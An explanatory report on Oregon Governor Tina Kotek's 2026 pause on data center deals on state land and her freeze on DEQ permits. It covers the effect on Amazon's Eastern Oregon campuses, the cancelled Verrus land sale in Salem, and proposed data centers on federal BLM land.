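# Governor Kotek's measures against data center growth in Oregon, and their effect in Eastern Oregon

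## Oregon's data centers and who has power over them

Oregon has more very large data centers than any US state except Virginia, and nearly all of them are in the state's sparsely populated east. In September 2026 Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat then running for reelection, endorsed a moratorium (temporary ban) on new data centers and told state agencies to stop making deals for them on state property. In October she told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing the air and water permits that new or expanded data centers need. That order also applied to private land, and in November the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County, about 200 miles from the state capital, asked a judge to lift it.

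The dispute is about money, pollution and who gets to decide, and poor information makes it worse. Columbia Riverkeeper, an environmental group that wants a moratorium, complained in *A Closer Look* (2026) that no state or federal agency collects data on data center projects and that the companies keep their power use secret. People who aren't seeking a moratorium make the same complaint.

### What a data center is

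A data center is a building full of computer servers that store data or run online services such as banking, film streaming and web search. In February, Jeff Omelchuck, a retired director of the industry group Infrastructure Masons, described what data centers contain to the Data Center Advisory Committee, a seven-member panel that Kotek appointed to study the industry and recommend policy. Besides servers, *Data Center Overview* (Omelchuck, 2026) lists transformers, backup generators with diesel tanks, and fans or cooling towers to remove heat. Pollution regulators are involved because the generators give off exhaust and some cooling systems produce wastewater.

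A hyperscale data center is a very large data center run by or for a company such as Amazon, Google or Meta, often as one of several buildings on a campus. There is no agreed size. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) used three criteria to identify hyperscale facilities. The operator had to be a big cloud or content company, or a landlord serving such companies at scale. The electrical capacity had to be in the tens of megawatts. The footprint, checked against satellite images, had to look like the large repeating blocks these companies build. Guidi and colleagues set no minimum floor area, because newer buildings for AI can draw far more power per square foot than older ones. The average facility on their national list had a capacity of about 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of servers.

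Nobody outside the companies knows how many of Oregon's data centers serve AI. Mark Gamba, the Democrat who chairs the House climate and energy committee, raised the subject with Amazon at a hearing on September 8. *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (Sierra, 2026) reports that an Amazon manager replied that the company's presence there predated the "latest generative AI craze" and would not say how many of its buildings were used for AI.

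Omelchuck's slide for the committee put the number of AI data centers in Oregon at zero, with a question mark. He had in mind the newest type of campus, which covers hundreds of acres and can draw a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more, such as an 800-acre, 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. That definition excludes ordinary cloud buildings near the Columbia River, which may rent out servers for AI along with everything else. Cleanview's *Data centers in Oregon* (2026), a tracker based on permits and other public records, does not label campuses as AI or not, because most new ones can do both kinds of work. Cleanview also lists one Oregon campus with plans for a gigawatt or more, so the count may not stay at zero even under Omelchuck's definition. Any claim that the state's hyperscale centers are or are not "AI data centers" is therefore a guess.

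### Why the industry came

Oregon has no sales tax, which saves data center companies money whenever they buy or replace servers. The Washington State Department of Revenue (2025) reported that developers consider sales tax exemptions important when choosing a site, and that Oregon offers property tax breaks instead. Many of these come through enterprise zones, areas where a local government can exempt new business investment from property tax for a set number of years. *The Oregonian* estimates that the property tax breaks total at least $450 million statewide in 2026.

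Cheap hydropower was the other main attraction, and Oregon's cool climate reduces the electricity needed for cooling. Operators measure waste by dividing a data center's total electricity use by the amount that reaches the computers. By Omelchuck's figures, this ratio is 1.3 to 1.8 for a data center that relies on conventional chillers and cooling towers, so cooling and other overhead add 30 to 80 percent to the electricity the computers use. In a cool climate, operators can lower the ratio to between 1.05 and 1.2 by blowing filtered outside air across the servers and misting it when needed. Jason Beebe, the mayor of Prineville in central Oregon, where Meta and Apple have data centers, named the climate and local tax incentives as the main reasons the companies chose his town. Oregon also has plenty of land, and several undersea cables from Asia come ashore there.

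Google opened its first data center in The Dalles, on the Columbia River, in 2006. S&P Global (2026) traced the growth of data centers in Hillsboro, west of Portland, to the heavy electrical equipment first installed for Intel's chip factories, which began expanding there around 1980. New data centers tend to be built near existing ones. Omelchuck called this "data center gravity" and told the committee that clusters keep growing until the community objects or something runs out, usually power.

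Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services, began building in Morrow and Umatilla counties 15 years ago, and Sierra counted the two among the first places in Oregon to welcome the industry. The company now has campuses in and around the towns of Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla. In Cleanview's ranking of Oregon's campuses by the capacity of the buildings now running, seven of the top ten are Amazon's in these two counties. The other three are Google's in The Dalles, Meta's in Prineville and one in Hillsboro that belongs to the data center company QTS. Oregon Public Broadcasting, or OPB (2026), estimated how much the industry's generators might pollute in a blackout. It chose the Lower Umatilla Basin, the stretch of Morrow and Umatilla counties along the Columbia, because the state's largest data centers, which use the most power, are there. Amazon also has plans outside the basin.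 In 2024 it bought 376 acres at Arlington in neighboring Gilliam County, which has no data centers yet.

### Why the counts differ

Counts of Oregon's data centers published in 2026 range from 100 to 146, mostly because some include only operating buildings and others add those planned or under construction. The economists whose study is described in the next part found 111 in operation and 32 planned or under construction. The Pew Research Center found 115 and 27 (Axios, 2026). Cleanview lists 100 operating, 12 under construction and 34 planned. With all categories included, the three totals are close, at 143, 142 and 146.

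Two other figures have circulated. The Corvallis Advocate's *Kotek Pauses Data Centers on State Land* (2026) gave "an estimated 144 data centers in Oregon", a number from a July slide by the same economists. It includes planned data centers, and its components add up to 143. Omelchuck's figure of 123 came from datacentermap.com, an online directory. His rough breakdown of about 10 telecommunications sites, 42 belonging to data center companies and 61 cloud hyperscale buildings adds up to 113.

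Sources also differ in what they count as one data center. Cleanview counts only whole buildings, and its 146 data centers are on 44 campuses. Some directories instead list facilities, which may be one or more rooms that a company rents inside a building, so one building can account for ten entries.

Morrow and Umatilla counties have "more than 50 data centers", as Sierra reported, but only a little over a dozen campuses, because each campus has several buildings. Columbia Riverkeeper listed six Amazon campuses in Umatilla County, at least five in Boardman and two more under construction there, and found that a typical Amazon campus has at least four buildings. Thirteen campuses with four buildings each would have 52 buildings. The match with Sierra's figure is partly luck, since two of the campuses were unfinished and some have more than four buildings, but the two figures clearly describe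 the same places.

Oregon's ranking also depends on what is counted. The state came ninth in Pew's list, which counts a closet-sized telecommunications site the same as an Amazon building. Guidi and colleagues, who counted only hyperscale facilities, put it second with 56, behind Virginia's 142 and ahead of Ohio's 38. Almost all of the 56 were in the eastern half of the state, according to OPB's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one US state* (2026). The hyperscale ranking is more useful for arguments about power, water or land.

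### What the ECOnorthwest study found

The fullest description of the industry is a study by ECOnorthwest, a Portland consulting firm, and the University of Virginia, with money from the Lemelson Foundation, a Portland nonprofit. Wirkkala and Ferreira (2026) presented preliminary findings to the Advisory Committee on July 31. The final report, *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026), came out on September 17 and takes no position on whether data centers are good for Oregon.

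The researchers began with a commercial database from S&P Global that lists each facility's location, size, type, opening date and power capacity. They added confidential employment records, county property tax records, utility and water information, and interviews. They did not independently verify everything they received, and they found some records inconsistent or missing, especially those on water use. The data on buildings are therefore much more reliable than the data on water.

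The 111 operating facilities have about 22.1 million square feet of floor space between them. The split between the two sides of the state is lopsided:

| | Eastern Oregon | Western Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Operating facilities | 70 | 41 |
| Operating floor space (million sq ft) | 15.74 | 6.32 |
| Planned or under construction | 9 | 23 |
| Planned floor space (million sq ft) | 1.89 | 5.05 |
| Direct employees | 2,205 | 425 |

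Terry Wirkkala, who led the project, told legislators in September that the eastern floor space would cover 270 football fields, including end zones. All 67 hyperscale facilities in the study are in the east, along with three facilities of other kinds. Using their own list of Oregon's hyperscale centers, Guidi and colleagues found an average size of 23,000 square meters, or roughly 250,000 square feet. The Oregon study's totals give a similar average of about 235,000 square feet, although the two lists differ and the data come from slightly different years.

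The absence of hyperscale centers in the west owes something to the labels. S&P Global sorts facilities by how they operate, and no particular number of megawatts or square feet makes one hyperscale. A building whose owner leases large blocks of space to major tenants is "wholesale", however big it is and even if the tenant is Amazon or Google. By Omelchuck's estimate, the largest cloud companies lease about 60 percent of the space in such multi-tenant buildings. Wholesale buildings make up 19 of the 32 planned facilities, against eight hyperscale ones. (The other five are shells, ready for computers that a later occupant will install.)

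Wirkkala and Ferreira expected floor space to grow over five years by 80 percent in the west and by 12 percent, or nearly two million square feet, in the east. If every planned building went up, the east would have about 17.6 million square feet and the west 11.4 million. The forecast covers only projects that the researchers could identify, and it assumes that the western ones can get electricity. S&P Global reported in August that power in Hillsboro takes much longer to secure than it used to, and that some active projects there have struggled to get enough for their full size. Building continues on a large scale in the east, where Amazon campuses in Boardman and Hermiston are two of the three biggest construction sites that Cleanview names.

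Data centers accounted for about 23 percent of Oregon's retail electricity sales in 2025, as OPB's *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (2026) reported from the study, and for about 0.2 percent of its jobs. In Morrow County, though, they directly employ more than a tenth of the workforce. The job figures count only the operators' own on-site staff, not contractors or construction crews, so they understate how many people work in the buildings. Mark Morgan, Hermiston's assistant city manager, told the Advisory Committee that location tracking had shown around 400 people at each of six hyperscale sites. That would total about 2,400 people, more than the study counted in all of Eastern Oregon, probably because the tracking included contractors.

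### Who decides what

To build a data center, a company needs land with the right zoning, a supply of power and pollution permits, and it may also seek a tax deal. No single government approves all of these, so the company goes to different offices for each.

| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Counties and cities | Zoning and building approval on private land; local property tax deals; local moratoriums |
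| Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) | Air and water pollution permits |
| Oregon Public Utility Commission | Rates of investor-owned utilities |
| Federal government | Use and sale of its own land |
| Legislature | Statewide law, including tax programs and any statewide moratorium |
| Governor | Direction of state agencies, including what they do with state property |

David Sykes, who chairs the Morrow County Board of Commissioners, told Sierra in September that the state can do what it wants with its own property, but that counties and cities decide whether a data center is built on private land. He is broadly right about zoning, although counties and cities must zone within statewide land use law. Local councils also have a large say over money. For example, the city council in The Dalles approved tax breaks for two new Google buildings in 2021. Councils can also block data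 centers, at least temporarily, as several Oregon communities have done with their own moratoriums.

The utility commission has limited influence in Amazon's part of the state. It sets rates for two investor-owned utilities, Portland General Electric and Pacific Power. Pacific Power has some territory in Morrow and Umatilla counties, but Amazon's Umatilla County campuses are in the territory of Umatilla Electric Cooperative, a customer-owned utility that sets its own rates.

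Neither the governor nor the county commissioners control federal land. The Dalles, where Google uses about a third of the city's water, wanted 150 acres of national forest to enlarge its reservoir, which required an act of Congress. The US House passed a bill in December 2025. Tribal governments have jurisdiction over land that the federal government holds in trust for them. J.D. Tovey, executive director of the Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation, told the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee that tribes were cautious about putting data centers on trust land, according to the committee's *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 1* (2026).

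The Legislature has the widest power over data centers. Earlier in 2026 it passed a bill, which Kotek signed, that pauses state tax breaks for them. It can also give the governor power, as it did in 2023, when it temporarily authorized Kotek to bring farmland inside the boundaries that limit where Oregon's cities can grow. She decided against using that authority for 373 acres at Hillsboro.

Without a law of that kind, a governor can act only through state agencies. In a September news release, Kotek's office acknowledged that the state currently had no power to impose a moratorium across Oregon. But one of those agencies, the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), issues air permits. Data centers commonly keep diesel generators for blackouts, and in early September DEQ was taking public comment on an air permit for Amazon's next facility near Boardman. Even after a county zones the land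 and approves the building, a project may have to wait for a permit from DEQ, which answers to the governor. Sykes's account reasonably left out this permitting power, since Kotek's measures then applied only to state property, but Kotek used it a month later.

### July to November 2026

- Early July: Kotek calls Oregon a "cheap date" for data centers and suggests that more changes are coming, as reported by VanderHart (2026), in *Oregon governor says state is a 'cheap date' for data centers*.
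- September 8: Kotek backs a moratorium, the news in OPB's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026), and halts unapproved data center requests for state land and buildings until July 1, 2027.
- October 9: Kotek directs DEQ to stop issuing air and water permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027.
- Late October: Rural leaders say the permit order blindsided them, in OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).
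- Mid-November: The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County ask a court to lift the permit pause, the subject of OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek's data center pause* (2026).

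## The cancelled land sale in Salem and the pause on state property

Kotek cancelled a data center deal on state property in Salem, the state capital, before she paused such deals across Oregon. On July 30, 2026, she told the Department of Administrative Services to end its contract to sell about 32 acres at the Mill Creek Corporate Center, a business park in southeast Salem, to the data center developer Verrus. The next day, Verrus applied to build on private land instead.

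### What Verrus planned

Verrus develops data centers and leases space in them to other companies. Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners, a spinoff of Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded it. w.media's *Verrus eyes US$ 5.1 billion data center campus in Salem, Oregon* (2026) described the original plan as three buildings and a utility substation on 75 acres, for cloud computing, AI and business services. The state's 32 acres would have made up a little under half of the site. The sale was due to close in October, according to *Oregon Governor Halts Data Center Project And Blocks Land Sale Approval* (Oladimeji, 2026).

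Verrus says its designs address the usual complaints about data centers by replacing diesel generators with batteries, recirculating cooling water, and using quieter equipment. In *How to build a more flexible, quieter, less obnoxious data center*, Roberts (2026) interviewed the company's chief executive, Nelson Abramson, about the designs and noted that both of its proposed sites, in Oregon and Michigan, had still met fierce local opposition.

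City officials had reasons to want the project. The city put the investment at more than $5 billion in *Topics of Interest* (2026), a question-and-answer page for residents. That was equal to about 30 percent of Salem's existing tax base of $16.7 billion. Verrus expected to create 75 permanent jobs. It already had approval for a three-year property tax exemption through an enterprise zone, which did not require a council vote. Salem set aside 828 acres at Mill Creek for industry in 2005, and its development code has allowed data centers there since 2014.

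Residents learned about the project late. The city signed a non-disclosure agreement with Verrus in March 2025, and over the following months its staff met the company several times to discuss site design, roads, utilities and the protection of old oak trees. Verrus released the city from the agreement on July 8, 2026, and five days later the city manager, Krishna Namburi, told the council about the project in public. Residents were angry at the council's next major discussion of the project, on July 27, and councilors voted that night to look into banning such agreements with data center companies (Salem Reporter, *Salem council votes to explore banning NDAs with data center companies*, 2026). Kotek cancelled the sale three days later.

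### When Kotek intervened

Kotek almost certainly intervened in the Salem project in July 2026. Dake (2026), in *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center*, reported the cancellation on July 30 as that day's news, and Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026) also places it in July. The Corvallis Advocate, republishing an Oregon Capital Chronicle story, wrote that she "intervened to stop" the project in March. That sentence could instead mean that Verrus proposed the data center in March, but March 2026 would be wrong for that too, because the company was already talking to the city a year earlier. The month may come from the March 2025 non-disclosure agreement.

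The date Kotek first heard of the project is less clear. The Oregon Governor's Office wrote in *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land for Proposed Salem Data Center* that she acted "upon learning of the proposed development", but gave no date. Some state employees must have known of the buyer, since a state agency had a contract with it. The city also said that Business Oregon, the state's economic development agency, is usually involved in early talks with companies. None of this shows that Kotek herself knew before July.

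Her statement that day was milder than her later remarks in September. She said she believed in "welcoming new investment, including in the technology sector", but that growth had to make sense for the community, its infrastructure and its natural resources. She did not say which of these conditions the Verrus project did not meet. Dake wrote that it was unclear whether her order fully cancelled the land deal, and whether Kotek could stop the project itself, a doubt that proved justified within a day.

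### The move to private land

On Friday, July 31, a Verrus subsidiary called Alderstone applied to the city for permission to build on three lots, totaling 100.2 acres, owned by two private companies, Capstone Mill Creek Logistics and Scannell Properties. The application is for two one-story buildings with a combined footprint of 600,000 square feet, as w.media reported in *Verrus data center filing sidesteps land-sale block and looming moratorium* (2026). The new site is larger than the old one, but the plan has one fewer building. Verrus probably had a version without the state's land ready before Kotek acted, because such a plan takes time to draw up.

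The application lists the project's value as $394 million, less than a tenth of the city's figure. w.media did not explain the gap. The smaller number may leave out the servers, which tenants often supply, or cover only a first phase.

Verrus also had reason to file that Friday, because an application already on file might escape the temporary moratorium on data centers that the city council was due to discuss the following Monday, August 3. The council had few other ways to refuse a data center. Where the code already allows one, city staff check the application against existing rules, and Salem said recent changes in state law limit its freedom to weigh broader policy. Neighbors get 14 days to comment and can appeal within 15 days of the decision. Only an appeal leads to a public hearing.

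OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026) reported on August 11 that the council had voted unanimously to begin the process of adopting a moratorium. Hillsboro had become the first Oregon city to adopt one on July 27, when its council stopped taking new land-use applications for data centers for 120 days. Most residents who testified supported the moratorium, according to OPB's *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (2026). The county's chamber of commerce, another business group and three unions, including those of electricians and carpenters, opposed it. The chamber wanted the city to wait until Kotek's Advisory Committee had finished its work.

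Kotek did not ask cities to wait. The week after she cancelled the Mill Creek sale, she said local governments were "doing the right thing in calling for a pause", according to the Oregon Governor's Office.

Verrus's protection from a Salem moratorium could depend on whether the city considered the application complete, w.media noted. City of Salem (2026) told Alderstone on August 28 that it was incomplete. Oregon law gives the applicant 180 days from the original filing, until January 27, 2027, to supply what is missing or tell the city that it won't. If Alderstone does neither, the application becomes void. A moratorium that came too late for Verrus would stop little else, since the city says very few sites in Salem have both the acreage and the zoning for a data center.

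The city consulted residents in the fall. It had a Data Center Task Force and an online survey, and it scheduled three town halls, the first two for September 15 and October 6, according to City of Salem's *Salem to Host First of Three Town Halls on Data Centers* (2026). In late November, Baxtel's trade directory entry *Verrus* still listed the project as "In Doubt", with the company trying to proceed on private land and planning to open in 2028. Baxtel also wrote that Salem had "initiated" a moratorium, which is consistent with the August vote to start the process but does not show that the council completed it.

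Kotek's order kept 32 acres out of the project but did not end it. Her October pause on air and water permits, which applies to private land, could be a bigger obstacle. However, a campus that uses batteries for backup power may have less need for an air permit than one with diesel generators.

### What the September directive halted

On September 8 Kotek extended her policy from one parcel to all state property. She did so through a letter to the heads of state agencies, signed by her chief of staff, Emerald Bogue. In *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, the Oregon Governor's Office called it a "directive". News reports have described it in different ways, and Sierra incorrectly called it an executive order, which is a formal document that the governor issues in her own name. The distinction probably made little difference to the agencies, which had a clear instruction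 from the governor's office either way.

The directive covers sales, transfers, leases and rentals, which would let a company build on state land or move into a state building. It also covers land-use permits. These are presumably permits to use state property, because cities and counties handle zoning on private land.

Easements and rights-of-way give someone a limited right to use or cross land that belongs to someone else, for example to run a power line, a water pipe or a fiber-optic cable. A company that owns its whole building site may still need one. Bogue's letter referred to "data center-related easements", and Kotek described the pause that day as covering any state land transaction "connected to a new data center". Read literally, those words include a pipe across state land to a data center on private land. This is the only way the directive could directly delay a private project,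 and summaries that describe the measure as a ban on building data centers on state land omit it.

The pause applies to "unapproved" requests, a term the governor's news release does not define. Bogue told agencies to stop work on "any pending discussions or requests", so the pause could apply to a company that had not filed a formal request. Deals that an agency had already approved can apparently go ahead. It is less clear what happens to deals that an agency has signed but not completed. The Mill Creek sale was at that stage in July, and Kotek ordered the contract terminated. A pause on unapproved requests, read literally, might not have stopped the sale.

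The pause lasts almost ten months, through July 1, 2027, unless the governor's office or the Legislature takes statewide action that changes it. Kotek can end it early or extend it without a vote. The date leaves time for the 2027 legislative session, when she plans to introduce a data center bill based on the Advisory Committee's recommendations. The committee was originally expected to produce a draft report in mid-September and a final one by October, but by the time of the directive, its recommendations were not due until the end of the year. Asked about the delay, Kotek spokesperson Luke Harkins said she had always maintained that the state "needs to get this right."

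Agencies with a relevant deal or discussion under way had six days, until September 14, to send Bogue a status report. She also asked them to tell her if they were unsure whether their work was related to data centers, perhaps because agencies can't always tell from an easement request what the power line or pipe is for.

### The rally and the limits of Kotek's authority

Kotek announced the directive at a rally outside the State Capitol, shortly before a House committee hearing on data centers. States Newsroom's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026) put the crowd at roughly 100, while Willamette Week reported several hundred. The organizers included Food & Water Watch, Columbia Riverkeeper and Oregon Rural Action, a nonprofit based in La Grande, in Eastern Oregon. They wanted a three-year moratorium, and some in the crowd shouted for Kotek to declare a state of emergency.

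Kotek said that she supported a moratorium for as long as it took to "make sure that any data center development is done on our terms." She did not say what those terms were, how long a moratorium should last or which data centers it should cover. Even so, this was a change of position. OPB reported that she had previously backed the right of cities and counties to adopt their own moratoriums, but had said that she would wait for the Advisory Committee before deciding on statewide policy. Now, before the committee had recommended anything, she wanted the Legislature to pass a statewide moratorium in 2027.

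Kotek told the crowd that the pause on state property "is what I can do right now under Oregon law" and that the Legislature "needs to step up next year." Her office's news release said more broadly that the state "currently lacks authority" to enact a statewide moratorium, although the Legislature could pass one.

Her pause on air and water permits a month later is hard to reconcile with her remark at the rally. Either she had more power in September than she said, or she exceeded her power in October. Her supporters can answer that withholding two kinds of permit is not a moratorium, because a project that needs neither could still go ahead. That difference may matter little for a large data center with diesel generators.

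### How much the pause stopped

Kotek announced the pause without knowing whether it would stop any proposals. A spokesman told Willamette Week that the agencies' status reports would help her find out how many it affected. When asked for details the same day, Harkins said, "That's as much as we can say at the moment." Her office's news release named only the Mill Creek project, which had moved to private land more than five weeks earlier.

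The pause had even less to apply to in the part of the state with the largest data centers. Tamra Mabbott, the planner for Morrow County, told Sierra that she did not think any of the data centers planned there involved state land. Her answer covers only her own county and does not rule out that a future project might need to run a line or pipe across state property.

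## Private land near Boardman and federal land near Hermiston

David Sykes and Tamra Mabbott, two Morrow County officials, told Sierra that Kotek's September announcements were unlikely to slow the projects already planned near Boardman. The story appeared two days after the rally, and its headline extended their prediction to Eastern Oregon as a whole.

Sykes said that local government decides what companies build on private land, and Mabbott believed that no data center planned in the county involved state land. If both were right, a pause on deals for state property would not stop any of the data centers planned near Boardman.

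### Who should decide

Sykes also said, "This should be left to the counties to decide what to do." Jim Doherty, one of his predecessors on the county board, disagrees with that view.

Doherty, a rancher and Republican who lost a primary for a state House seat in 2026, traveled from Boardman to Salem on September 8 to speak at the rally where Kotek announced the pause. "The honeymoon is over," he said of Oregon and its data centers. He wanted the state to clamp down on the industry, and he thought rural and urban Oregonians could agree on that. His remarks don't contradict Sykes's prediction that the pause would do little around Boardman. If Sykes was right, people who agreed with Doherty had more reason to ask for something stronger.

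Doherty expected that by November about 80 percent of people "on both sides" would call data centers the most important issue in Oregon. A poll described in OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026) partly supports him. Nearly two-thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban, and more than 70 percent opposed a data center near their home. But those questions didn't measure how important the issue was to voters, and the statewide results don't show what people in Morrow County think.

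On November 5, residents of Irrigon, a town of about 2,000 people near Boardman, raised concerns about data centers at a city planning meeting, according to OPB's *Morrow County data center growth brings both promotion and pushback* (2026). Barrett Dash, a farmer, was worried about water and asked what the town had gained from the 11 data centers around it when it still had no grocery store. He and another resident, Gary David, wanted county officials to be more open.

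The argument for local control is weaker if residents can't follow what their officials are doing. Kaleb Lay, policy director of Oregon Rural Action, said in August that public officials in the area had signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon that were still in force. He thought most of the Boardman City Council had signed one, but he wasn't certain. In his experience, people don't learn about a data center until it is built. Lay campaigns against the industry, and his claim about the council needs checking, but Salem's agreement with Verrus shows that such secrecy happens in Oregon.

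On the evening of the Irrigon meeting, Morrow County and Amazon held an event in Boardman to promote data centers. Amazon's representatives and the county's planning staff had separate displays on how data centers work and how a company gets one approved. Gus Peterson, a county commissioner, said the county was trying to answer residents' questions. The event gave people information that Dash and David had asked for, but it also brought the officials who review data center applications together with the main applicant at a promotional event.

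### What Amazon told legislators

Mark Gamba, who chairs the House Interim Committee on Climate, Energy, and Environment, opened its September 8 hearing by saying the purpose was "information gathering" and not politics. Sierra described the hearing as mild-mannered. State environmental regulators, the ECOnorthwest researchers, and industry representatives spoke.

Amazon sent two executives, Sheena Sharma and Courtney Lee. The industry argued that data centers have become "critical to the way we live and work". That is a reason to have them somewhere, but it doesn't settle how many Oregon should have or on what terms.

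Sharma and Lee had been part of Amazon's work with local officials for years. OPB reported that in July 2023 an Amazon representative congratulated a newly elected commissioner of the Port of Morrow, an inland industrial port, and offered to introduce her to Sharma and Lee. Such relationships may help explain why Morrow County leaders were friendlier to the industry than Kotek was, although the jobs and money it brings could also explain that.

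Amazon was not pulling back. It was going ahead with the facility near Boardman whose air permit DEQ had opened for public comment.

### Amazon's next facility near Boardman

Sierra did not give the new facility's name, size or exact location. Amazon has at least two plans near Boardman that could fit the description, and they differ greatly in size.

Amazon calls the larger project "Exascale", a term from supercomputing. *As new data centers are headed to Eastern Oregon* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Amazon bought more than 1,000 acres that could become the site of the state's first exascale data center. Lay, interviewed on Hernandez's program, put the site at 1,300 acres, about the size of the city of Boardman, and its power use at one gigawatt. He believed it would be the largest data center in the Pacific Northwest.

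State of Oregon (2026) supports Lay's acreage, listing a 1,278-acre "Exascale" site that Morrow County rezoned in September 2025. The gigawatt figure is Lay's own, but it is plausible for a site that big. Percheron, a data center that another company has planned nearby, would use up to 300 megawatts on 275 acres, or about 1.1 megawatts per acre. Lay's numbers for Exascale work out to about 0.8 megawatts per acre.

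The smaller plan is a fourth Amazon building at Boardman's airport, which Cleanview lists at 75 megawatts. The permit that DEQ took comments on may have been for that building, which would add to an existing cluster, or for Exascale, a project more than ten times as large.

#### What the county had to approve

Much of the open land around Boardman is zoned for exclusive farm use, which Oregon's statewide planning goals protect. A company that wants to put a data center there must first persuade the county to rezone the land.

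In the Percheron application, the developer, Rowan, asked to change the county's comprehensive plan and rezone 274 acres from farm to industrial use, according to a planning agenda from Morrow County (2023). Rowan also needed exceptions to the statewide goals on farmland, public facilities and urban growth. The application included a rule that would allow only a data center on the land. The county approved the rezoning in September 2023.

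The Exascale rezoning was nearly five times as large. The county moved the 1,278 acres from farm use to light industrial and at the same time moved 1,605 acres into farm use from "Space Age Industrial", a local category without farmland protection. On paper, the county gained 327 acres of protected farmland.

Lay objected that the rezoning relied on an assumption that the Exascale site had no agricultural value, although almost 2,000 acres of grapes grow across the road. The nearby vineyard is a good reason to ask for evidence for that assumption, but whether the site itself could grow grapes depends on its own soil and water. The acreage totals can't be used to settle this because they count every acre equally.

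County approval does not guarantee that a data center gets built. Johnson Economics' *Economic Impact Analysis of a Prospective Data Center Development Project* (2023), which Rowan commissioned, described Percheron as four buildings with nearly a million square feet of space and a cost of about $2.3 billion. Rowan expected it to be fully running in the first half of 2025, but Cleanview still lists it as planned. Kotek's September directive did not cause the delay, because the project was already more than a year late when she issued it.

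#### The air permit

The state is involved in private projects mostly through DEQ. *Data Center Air Quality Permitting* (Loyd, 2026) reported in July that 39 data center campuses in Oregon had air permits, including 16 around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla. Amazon and DEQ had therefore been through the permitting process many times before September.

Earlier, in 2024, DEQ asked for comments on the same kind of permit for PDX194, an Amazon data center near Hermiston. According to the agency's notice, printed in the Hermiston Herald's *DEQ requests comments on air quality permit for Hermiston data center*, the permit limited emissions from the backup diesel generators during maintenance checks, readiness tests and other approved non-emergency use. Amazon needed the permit to build and run the facility.

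Kotek's September directive did not affect this process, because an air permit for generators on Amazon's own land is not a request for state property. The table lists the main approvals for a data center on private land near Boardman.

| Approval | Who grants it | What the September directive did |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning from farm to industrial use | Morrow County, under statewide planning rules | Nothing |
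| Site plan and buildings | County or city | Nothing |
| Local property tax deal | Local governments | Nothing |
| Electricity supply | Local utility | Nothing |
| Air permit for diesel generators | DEQ | Nothing |
| Water permit, if the site needs its own | DEQ | Nothing |
| Easement for a pipe or power line across state land | The state agency in charge of the land | Paused it, unless already approved |

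### Whether the officials were right

Based on the facts in September, Sykes and Mabbott were right about Boardman. Kotek had paused only one of the approvals in the table, and a project might never need it. Her support for a moratorium had no legal force without a vote of the Legislature. If it affected companies in the meantime, it may have encouraged them to apply sooner.

The wider claim in Sierra's headline was reasonable too, but it had less behind it, since Mabbott had spoken only about Morrow County.

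The officials based their prediction on who owned the land, but ownership does not affect DEQ's power over permits. Their prediction did not address a freeze on those permits, which was still a month away. They had little reason to expect one, given what Kotek had said at the rally about the limits of her authority.

### Copia's plan for federal land

Kotek's pause on state property does not apply to federal land, which makes up about half of Oregon. Copia Power, a California company that develops battery storage and data centers, wants to build a data center named Charlestown on 106 acres of federal land near Hermiston, in Umatilla County. OPB's *Data centers proposed on federal land in Eastern Oregon, Western states* (2026) reported that Charlestown would be the state's first data center on federal public land.

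The Bureau of Land Management, or BLM, manages the site. The agency oversees more than 245 million acres, mostly in the West, for uses such as grazing, logging and recreation. Data centers are a new use. In a July 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told the Interior and Energy departments to find federal land for them and to "offer appropriate authorizations". The order also created a fast track for projects that use 100 megawatts of power, according to *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026) by the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes the policy.

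By late September 2026, companies had proposed at least 12 data centers on more than 17,500 acres of BLM land in six Western states. Charlestown is one of the smaller ones. A project south of Boise, Idaho, would cover more than 3,200 acres.

Copia applied several months after Trump signed the order and submitted a draft development plan on May 8, 2026. BLM had not approved the project when OPB reported on it in September. In November, OPB said only that Copia had taken steps toward building there. The company is further along in southern Idaho, where BLM was starting an environmental review of another data center it has proposed, but that project had no approved federal timeline.

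Charlestown is another Eastern Oregon project that a pause on state property would not stop, which is consistent with the officials' prediction. BLM, not Umatilla County, will determine whether Copia can use the land, which conflicts with Sykes's view that counties should decide.

### The Nevada ruling

The first data center that BLM approved on its land ran into trouble within about two months. In June 2026 the agency allowed Townsite, a project near Boulder City, Nevada, to build on 88.5 acres. The Bureau of Land Management's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* cited Trump's order. (Some news reports date the approval to July.)

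In 2023, BLM gave the developer a right-of-way, which is permission to use federal land for a stated purpose, to build a solar plant with batteries on the same parcel. In 2025, the developer asked to build a data center instead. BLM amended the right-of-way without a new environmental review or public comment period, according to Groetzinger (2026) in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, an article for the Center for Western Priorities. The agency reasoned that a data center "is essentially like" the solar plant and would have similar effects.

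Boulder City and an environmental group, the Center for Biological Diversity, appealed in July. By September 1 the Interior Board of Land Appeals had suspended the approval while it considered the case. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. According to *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026), the board found that BLM had probably broken that law by relying on the solar study, because the two projects were not "substantially the same". It also found that the permanent harm construction was likely to do outweighed the money the developer would lose by waiting.

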